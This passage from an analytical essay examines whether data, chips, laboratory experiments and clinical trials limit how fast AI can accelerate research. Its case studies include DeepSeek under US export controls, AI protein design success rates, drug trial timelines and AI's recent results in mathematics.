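Millidge's claim seems broadly right for small models, and it both weakens and supports the bottleneck argument. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that AI researchers could speed up this kind of progress by testing many ways of selecting data and keeping what works. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages. Better selection gets more out of a fixed stock of data, so the improvements must eventually run out unless somebody adds to it.

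### Paying experts for new data

AI companies now pay people to add to the supply of human-written training data. Millidge describes doctors and people with PhDs writing questions, example answers and explanations aimed at particular skills. Companies also buy *training environments*, in which AI agents can practise a task and have the result scored. Some are close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon.

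In August 2025, Millidge estimated that two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had annual revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies. Epoch AI has since reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data, including training environments. They probably spend much more on compute, but they would not be spending billions on data if human input were a solved problem.

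Companies spend this money on expert-made tasks rather than bulk text. They get more from the tasks because a model can attempt each one thousands of times. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that price, $1 billion would buy less than 1% of the text. Automatic checking has greatly reduced the human work needed for each hour of useful practice, but companies still have to pay for the work that remains.

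Millidge expects slower progress for this reason. If companies have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, Millidge argues, their models must still lack people's general ability to learn, and covering all of human knowledge this way would be very slow and expensive. AI systems already help to build the tasks, which should lower the cost, but they help less where nobody can write a reliable check, as in most open-ended work. As in Reed's argument about practice, a shortage of data for such work may limit what AI systems can do in the rest of the economy without slowing AI research itself, because improvements to algorithms are comparatively easy to check.

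Rewriting and practice can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. A model can work out new consequences of what people have written, as it does in mathematics, but it can't learn the effect of an untested drug by rereading the same papers. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI systems will have to learn from experiments and other contact with the real world to know more about it than people do.

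## Chinese laboratories with restricted access to chips

US export controls have created a rough natural experiment on the effects of scarce computing power. Since 2022, the US government has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, whose AI companies employ many highly skilled researchers. These companies have stayed fairly close to their American rivals, as we would expect if ingenuity can replace chips. But they have also used American chips in other countries and learned from American models, which makes the result harder to interpret.

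### Four years of controls

The US government introduced the first controls in October 2022, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market. It calculates about as fast as the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the government extended the controls to the H800.

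The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the later history as uneven. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later"; Cornelißen, 2026). Data centres that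 already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

Nearly all the evidence on Chinese models therefore comes from a period when their developers still had restricted access to American chips.

### What DeepSeek saved

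DeepSeek published the best-known evidence of substitution in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a *mixture of experts*, in which much of the network consists of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and uses only those with the highest scores. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (5.5%) for each token, whereas a conventional language model uses all of its parameters.

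DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better and took 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million, on H100s).

V3 activates fewer parameters, which can explain almost all of that difference. Llama has a conventional design, so it uses 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on about the same amount of text. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's achievement, because Google researchers had published work on mixtures of experts years earlier and Meta had not used that design for Llama.

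DeepSeek's figures fit the published design, though some people have doubted them. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. On that basis, each of DeepSeek's chips carried out about 340 trillion operations a second and each of Meta's about 330 trillion. Both rates are realistic for this hardware.

Lower numerical precision helped DeepSeek's chips work at almost the same rate as Meta's, despite their slower connections. Developers commonly train with 16 bits for each number. DeepSeek used 8 for much of the arithmetic, which halves the memory for those numbers and can double the speed of the calculation. It also had its chips exchange data while they were calculating. Since the two companies' rates were so close, these measures seem to have done little more than offset the slower connections and the extra communication that a mixture of experts requires.

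For V4, the successor to V3, DeepSeek cut the precision of the experts' parameters to 4 bits. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic on existing chips, although future hardware could make the arithmetic a third more efficient. Like the savings from better kernels, the savings from lower precision are limited, because two more halvings would bring 4 bits down to 1.

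DeepSeek's other main saving is in working memory. While a model reads or writes a text, it stores information about every earlier token in a *KV cache*, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache grows with the text and can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 compresses the information stored about each token. V4 also combines the entries for neighbouring tokens, and some parts of the network use only the most relevant combined entries.

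For a text of a million tokens, the larger version of V4 needs 10% as much cache as V3.2, an update of V3, and 27% as much arithmetic for each new token. Its cache is about 2% of the size that a common conventional design would need. Storing most of the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 accounts for nearly a factor of two of that reduction. DeepSeek compressed the cache further in a smaller model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

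The memory savings mainly make finished models cheaper to run. They also help research, because reinforcement learning and AI agents both require running models a great deal. The savings help much less with pretraining.

DeepSeek has improved its methods and increased its computing power, as American companies do, rather than using better methods to get by on fewer chips overall. The smaller version of V4 activates 13 billion parameters, and its pretraining took about three-quarters as much arithmetic as V3's by the same rule of thumb. It still beat V3.2 on most tests when DeepSeek compared the two before fine-tuning, although some of the improvement may come from training on more than twice as much text. But the larger version took about three times as much arithmetic as V3.

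None of these figures shows how much DeepSeek saved on experiments, which the bottleneck argument is mostly about. The $5.6 million for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs. If the final run used 12–23% of research and development compute, as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would have been $25–45 million. A cheaper design reduces the cost of each large experiment, but DeepSeek may have needed many experiments to find it.

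### The gap in late 2026

The best Chinese models are about three months behind the best public American ones on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. For each open model, Raschka measures the time from when a public proprietary model first scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a score based on many tests, to when the open model's parameters became public.

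| Open-weight model | Company | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 2026 | 175 |

A model falls further behind every day until its developer replaces it. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

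Other measures mostly give a slightly larger gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla also calculates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, with the best closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can. DeepSeek judged that its V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months in reasoning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a wider gap in cybersecurity, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

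Benchmarks can also make models look closer than they are in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of tests for models from different years, because people design each test for the models of its time. They think hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, despite the attention it received in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

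All these comparisons use public models. As Raschka points out, American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories is probably larger. Even so, a gap of a few months after four years of controls is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress depends on chips alone. Amazon is not subject to the controls and has one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet its model Ergo is about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Having plenty of chips is evidently not enough to produce a leading model, though Amazon's result doesn't show how few chips would be enough.

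### Chips and answers from abroad

DeepSeek's efficient designs account for only part of the small gap. Chinese developers have also "long relied on" using chips abroad and training on the output of leading American models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* (November 2026). The article describes a clampdown on both tactics by the US government and American AI companies.

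Cornelißen relays a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in Moonshot's development of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. To the extent that this is true, K3 doesn't show what researchers can do without advanced chips, because Moonshot had access to them abroad. Nobody has published how much of the company's computing power was overseas, so outsiders can't separate the effect of those chips from the effect of better methods.

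Moonshot was still short of chips after K3 came out. In July 2026, the company stopped accepting new subscribers (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that demand over 48 hours had come close to the limit of Moonshot's capacity, and that the company responded by reserving its computing power for existing customers and trying to add capacity.

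Training one model on another's answers is called *distillation*. Companies often do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. But a company that distills a competitor's stronger model saves chips only because the competitor already used chips to train that model.

Recent delays suggest that distillation from American models has been important. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One source partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

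In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, it will be a good example of real substitution, because a company that couldn't finish a large model on time will have got similar performance from a much smaller one. However, the parameter count alone doesn't show how much computing power Z.ai used, and the smaller model may also have benefited from earlier distillation.

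### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027.

This is a forecast from anonymous insiders, made at a time when Chinese companies have reason to complain about the rule. Still, Moonshot's staff know how much more efficient their own work could become. They evidently don't expect to find enough efficiency gains within one development cycle to make up for the missing chips, but they do expect to keep releasing major models. The estimate is therefore evidence against both the idea that efficiency gains can easily replace chips and the idea that progress would stop without them.

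Turning the estimate into an elasticity of substitution requires some assumptions. If each release brings the same improvement as before, doubling the interval between releases halves the pace of progress. With equal weights on compute and cognitive labour, Moonshot would have to lose 50% of its compute to slow down this much if the two were perfect complements, 75% if the elasticity were 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), and 85% if it were 2.58, the higher of the estimates from Whitfill and Wu.

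The calculation would therefore be informative if Moonshot disclosed what share of its compute is overseas. A share near 50% would suggest that its researchers can do very little without the overseas chips, while a share of 85% or more would suggest that they can replace a good deal of computing power. Foreign chips were reportedly important to Kimi K3, which is weak evidence that the share is large.

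Even knowing the exact share would not settle the question, because some of the delay may have nothing to do with research. A training run of a given size takes about twice as long on half as many chips, even if the researchers already know what to train. Moonshot might also adapt better over several years than by the next release. But a company that has been short of chips for years has presumably already found the easiest ways to save computing power.

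A slowdown of this size would soon show up in comparisons between the two countries. If Moonshot had been keeping pace with the American leaders and its pace then halved, a three-month lag would grow to nine months within a year. If the lag stayed near three months with the overseas chips actually gone, that would be much better evidence of substitution than anything in the record so far. The comparison would also have to account for the crackdown on distillation, which is happening at the same time.

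### Following and leading

Even a company with no overseas chips and no access to American models' answers would benefit from being behind, because it would know which results are possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, about four months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek still had to work out a method, but it already knew that the approach could work. DeepSeek's V4 similarly uses Muon, the optimiser that came out of the public NanoGPT speedrun.

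A three-month lag therefore doesn't show how fast the leaders would have progressed with the follower's chips. Chinese companies discover methods themselves and publish designs, but they have not yet had to lead the whole field with a restricted supply of chips.

There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy chips freely, and the companies that attract attention are the ones that coped best. DeepSeek's success doesn't independently confirm Whitfill and Wu's elasticity estimates either, because their data include DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", but this constraint isn't visible in the finished models.

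The controls reduced the supply of chips for a limited number of human researchers, whereas automated research would greatly increase the cognitive labour applied to a given stock of chips. A company might cope well with losing some chips because its existing projects were wasteful, and still gain little from having a thousand times as many researchers.

DeepSeek's record weakens the objection that useful workarounds will come only from very advanced AI. Human researchers trained a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B with an eleventh of the chip-hours, partly by building on a technique that was already public. But an 11-fold saving is about three and a half doublings, and Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion requires nearly 17 within a year. AI systems doing research might find the remaining doublings much faster than people could, or activating fewer parameters and using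 fewer bits might already have provided most of the savings those methods can give.

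## Laboratory work and clinical trials, with mathematics as a contrast

Researchers in medicine and materials science need physical experiments, which take laboratories, materials and, for drugs, volunteers. AI can replace an experiment only by predicting its result so well that nobody needs to run it. It has come closest to this in predicting the shapes of proteins.

### Predicting protein shapes

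A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape by experiment, researchers often grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, or freeze the protein and image it with an electron microscope. This can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape of a typical protein in minutes.

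AlphaFold starts from the order of a protein's amino acids and searches databases for related proteins in other species. Two positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation at one often has to compensate for a mutation at the other. A neural network combines many such hints to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, and another part of the network converts these estimates into positions in space. The program refines the result by passing it through the network several more times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

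*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports AlphaFold's results in a 2020 contest whose organisers held back newly measured protein structures. AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold does worse on proteins without a single stable shape. It gave confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. It usually predicts only one shape for proteins that switch between several, and it predicts the effects of single mutations poorly. The 2020 version also leaves out drugs and other molecules attached to the protein, which AlphaFold 3 added in 2024.

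Even high-confidence predictions can be wrong. In 2024, Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray measurements and found that errors in the highest-confidence parts were about twice as large as those in experimental structures. About a tenth of these parts were too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design. They recommend treating predictions as very useful hypotheses and testing them when the details matter.

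AlphaFold could replace so many experiments because it learned from the results of earlier ones. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers have been filling since 1971. The archive's American operators estimate that redoing an average structure would cost about $100,000, so reproducing the whole training set would cost around $17 billion. DeepMind's main training run took about eleven days. Few other fields have a similar archive from which to build such a cheap proxy for experiments.

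DeepMind has since published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. Nobody would have paid to measure most of these structures, so the predictions can't all count as experiments saved.

### Designing new proteins

Drug developers often want a protein that doesn't exist yet, such as a *binder*, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target and blocks or activates it. AI systems can now propose binders quickly, but somebody has to make each one and test whether it attaches to the target.

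OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes a test on five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes by reasoning and writing code, without using a specialised biology model. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) ("OpenAI says GPT-6 can design protein structures independently, but its experimental success rate still trails specialised models") compares this rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is loose because the targets differed.

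The success rate determines how much laboratory work a project needs. If each design has a probability *p* of binding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs binds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of a binder, researchers therefore have to test

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

designs, rounded up. The table also gives the cost at $200 a design, roughly what Proteinbase's *Protein Design Competition* implies by budgeting over $1 million to test more than 5,000 designs in an automated laboratory.

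| Share of designs that bind | Designs to test for a 95% chance of a binder | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $599,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $59,800 |
| 11% | 26 | $5,200 |
| 19% | 15 | $3,000 |
| 27% | 10 | $2,000 |
| 50% | 5 | $1,000 |

Raising the success rate from 1% to 11% reduces the number of tests needed by 273, and raising it further to 27% reduces the number by only another 16. Success rates below 1% were common before RFdiffusion came out in 2023, so better prediction has already removed most of the testing at this stage.

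However, designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) ("OpenAI designs proteins with GPT-6; 35 tested designs bound their intended targets") lists OpenAI's successes for the five targets as 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each, the success rate was 28% for the easiest target and 1.6% for the hardest. Testing 26 designs for the hardest target would then give a one-in-three chance of finding a binder, and a 95% chance would require testing about 190.

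Anthropic had run a similar test a few months earlier, in which Claude designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to the company's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*. The testing laboratory, Adaptyv, found that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, or 26.8%. *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the 90 designs for the remaining target bound. If every design had an independent 26.8% chance of binding, the probability of 90 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion. A laboratory can't know in advance whether a target is like this, so it may spend a lot on tests that were never going to succeed.

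Much of Claude's success came from other people's work. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) points out that Claude ran existing design programs and followed 16,000 words of instructions compiled by an expert. Two days later, *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) credited the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, a new structure-prediction model that Claude was instructed to use for scoring designs. On this account, better prediction did reduce the laboratory work, but the improvement came from a specialised model rather than from Claude's general intelligence. Claude replaced weeks or months of scarce specialist labour for each target.

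Some of the reduction in laboratory work also required more computing power. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) gives a limit of $10,000 of computing per target, about twice the cost of testing 26 designs. An internal Anthropic model has since made more than 30 of the open-source biology models run about four times faster, so this cost should fall. Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) estimates that laboratory testing of the designs probably cost over $100,000.

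OpenAI's other laboratory results suggest that AI does better when it starts from something that already works. When its models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 70% of 182 new sequences bound. Designing binders for new targets is harder. To turn a binder into a drug, developers must also show that it is stable, binds only its target, has the intended effect and does no harm. OpenAI acknowledged, when describing an earlier protein model, that computer tests are often of limited value because nobody knows whether a better score means a more useful protein.

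Pinching (2026) writes in *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms* that the bottleneck has moved from design to experimental validation. Carterra makes the measuring instruments, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the view is consistent with the figures above.

### Clinical trials

Testing a drug on people takes much longer than designing it. The industry association BIO and its partners examined drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found the following averages.

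| Stage | Length | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (mainly safety, in a small group) | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 (first good evidence of whether it works) | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 (large comparison with other treatment or a placebo) | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |

That adds up to 10.5 years, and only 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. Suppose finding a molecule and preparing it for trials takes another five years. If AI did that overnight, a successful drug would take 10.5 years instead of 15.5, so development would be less than 1.5 times as fast.

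The COVID-19 vaccines are an extreme example of testing taking longer than design. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised it in December, after nine months of human testing. Even that was unusually quick, because governments paid for factories before the results were in, companies overlapped the trial phases, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups.

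The vaccine trials therefore show that money and organisation can greatly shorten trials without any new science. Some of the remaining delay was administrative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. But most diseases progress slowly. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, plus the time to recruit patients.

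AI has shortened some of the work around trials. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health built TrialGPT, which matches patients to suitable trials, and found in a small test that it cut screening time by about 43%. The company Unlearn uses AI to predict how each patient would probably fare on a placebo. Statisticians can then adjust for these predictions and get an equally precise result with a smaller control group. The European Medicines Agency accepted this method for some trials in 2022. Smaller trials fill up sooner, but each patient still has to take the drug for as long.

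Better drugs would help more. Most failures happen in Phase 2, when drugs that looked good in the laboratory turn out not to work in patients. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results for AI-discovered molecules. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, but ten drugs are too few to distinguish that rate from the usual 29%. If those rates held and the later stages stayed the same, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would reach the market, so companies would have to test five or six drugs for each approval instead of about 13. As with binders, better prediction would mean fewer failed tests, but each successful drug would still have to go through all its trials.

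Later results have been mixed. Insilico Medicine, which used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, took only about 18 months from the start of its project to find a candidate drug for a fatal lung disease. The first controlled results in patients, published in 2025, came from a 12-week trial with 71 people. Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its drug for a brain blood-vessel disorder that year, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

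The most advanced computer-designed drug is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose developers relied heavily on physics simulations and machine learning. Takeda, which bought the drug, reported successful Phase 3 trials in December 2025. The results are good evidence that computer-designed drugs can work, but zasocitinib went through the same trials as any other drug.

### What regulators accept instead

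Regulators already accept substitutes for some tests. A 2022 American law, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, ended the requirement to test drugs on animals before testing them on people, and allowed evidence from human cells, miniature organs on chips and computer models instead. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with antibody drugs.

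Alternatives to animal tests can be better than the tests they replace. Ewart and colleagues tested 27 drugs on small devices lined with living human liver cells. The devices detected 87% of the drugs that had harmed patients' livers, some of which had looked safe in animals, and did not flag any safe drugs as harmful. But this method still requires laboratory experiments, and it does not replace tests in patients.

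The most common shortcut in human trials is a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that changes sooner than the outcome doctors care about. Regulators can approve an HIV drug, for example, after months of data showing that it reduces the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting years to see whether it prevents deaths. But a drug can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden death. In a later large trial of two of the drugs, 7.7% of the patients who took them died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo.

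A more capable AI might find better surrogates, or identify which existing ones are reliable. Confirming this would still require comparing the surrogates with what happens to patients. Past trials contain a lot of this evidence, so AI could make some progress by analysing them. Regulators will waive human trials of whether a treatment works only in special cases. Under the FDA's "Animal Rule", a company can use animal tests to show that a treatment for a disease such as anthrax works, because deliberately infecting people would be unethical. It still has to test the treatment's safety in people.

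### Automated laboratories

If experiments are unavoidable, robots may be able to do more of them. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes solid materials without human help. Robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. Software identifies what each sample contains and chooses another recipe if the intended material is missing.

Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. It tested 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them worked. In 2024, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They estimated that two-thirds of the successes were probably known materials in which different elements randomly share the same positions in the crystal. The A-Lab team had predicted versions in which each element has its own positions. The two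 versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the software did not distinguish them.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, and acknowledged that people can analyse such data better. A-Lab did make samples around the clock, so his defence is fair on that point. But the critics' objection matters more for research, because a laboratory gains little from producing results faster if it misreads them. The bottleneck had moved from making samples to interpreting their X-ray patterns, which required expert judgement.

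Automation works better when the result is easy to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used a robotic laboratory to cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40%, after trying about 36,000 mixtures. Like METR's agents on the speedrun, GPT-5 made up for limited insight by running many tests. Robotic laboratories make experiments less scarce and cheaper to run, but they can't make cells grow or diseases progress much faster.

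### Mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory by writing it in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is often much easier than checking the proof.

AI systems have made rapid progress in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with Claude in November 2026. The formal proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), too many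 for anyone to check by reading.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. One 199-page paper proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement takes only nine lines, so a mathematician can quickly see what the computer has checked.

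OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for about 9% of them, which is close to the success rate of OpenAI's protein designs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that solving ten earlier problems took about $2,000 worth of computing, or $200 each, the same as the cost of testing one protein. (Leech and colleagues' rough estimate for the October results is $100 to $1,000 each.) The important difference is that a correct proof is finished and other mathematicians can build on it the same day, whereas a protein that binds its target still needs years of testing.

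These results count against some doubts about AI's research ability. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades, so the solutions weren't already in old papers. The models also didn't mostly search for counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A shortage of good ideas was evidently holding mathematics back, and AI supplied them.

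But we can't learn from mathematics how well thinking replaces experiments, because mathematics had hardly any experiments to replace. A medical researcher using the same AI would still have nothing like Lean to check whether a drug works. The mathematical results are more relevant to AI research, where theory sometimes leads to better algorithms, though developers usually still need a training run to find out whether one helps.

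Even in mathematics, other inputs may now become scarce. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, worries that good open problems are running out. Anyone can invent unlimited new problems, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but hardly any of them would teach mathematicians anything. Finding the ones that would takes research taste, which is again in short supply, although AI has become very good at nearly everything else in mathematics.

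Human attention is scarce as well. *Q* (2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, reports that new paper submissions in some areas of mathematics have doubled in less than a year, and that the value of the extra work is hard to measure. Counts of solved problems can also mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list.

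In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some to emerge as people understand the ideas. Turning those ideas into technology will usually require building and testing something.

### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect AI to cause about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument starts with the growth of the world's research effort, which is less than 5% a year. They estimate that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people, which implies growth of roughly 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much of the thinking as people do, total cognitive labour will rise very quickly.

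MacAskill and Moorhouse predict the fastest progress in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect slower progress in particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. The evidence from 2026 fits this ranking very well. They still predict a century's worth of progress overall, which implies that the slow fields won't hold back the rest too much.

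A rough calculation shows how much this assumes. Suppose research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology advancing at its usual pace, because ideas get harder to find. Over a century, that is a 50-fold increase. Fitting the same progress into ten years would take ten times today's effort at the start and, after the same 50-fold increase, about 500 times today's effort by the end.

The CES formula can show where this effort might come from if we replace compute in it with physical inputs, such as laboratories, and give them the same weight as cognitive labour. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity is 1, cognitive labour would have to rise about 250,000-fold if the world built no more laboratories. If it grew 25-fold a year, this would take less than four years, so the forecast looks quite reasonable.

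With an elasticity of 0.7, the manufacturing figure that Epoch AI used, more thinking alone could raise research effort at most fivefold. A century of progress in a decade would then require about 100 times as much laboratory capacity by the end of the decade, or growth of 58% a year. Without more laboratories, the elasticity would have to be above 0.9. Nobody has measured the elasticity for science as a whole, and it surely differs between fields, so the estimate of a century of progress in a decade is much less certain than the growth of AI's cognitive labour makes it seem.

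MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to set off explosive industrial growth, which might provide the laboratories. A hundredfold increase in ten years is hard to imagine with human construction workers and technicians, but perhaps not with enough robots. Research would still need the laboratories, as the bottleneck argument holds, and progress would have to wait for industry to build them.

More laboratories also wouldn't shorten a chain of trials in which each depends on the last, just as more chips can't run the later steps of a training run before the earlier ones. If each drug programme takes 10.5 years and builds on the results of the one before, a century has room for nine or ten. To fit them into a decade, developers would have to get each drug from its first human trial to approval in about a year. Moderna did this in nine months for an infection that was spreading worldwide. For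 a drug meant to slow ageing or prevent dementia, developers would need a surrogate measure that predicts within months how patients will fare over many years, and they would have to run the long trials at least once to check whether it is reliable.
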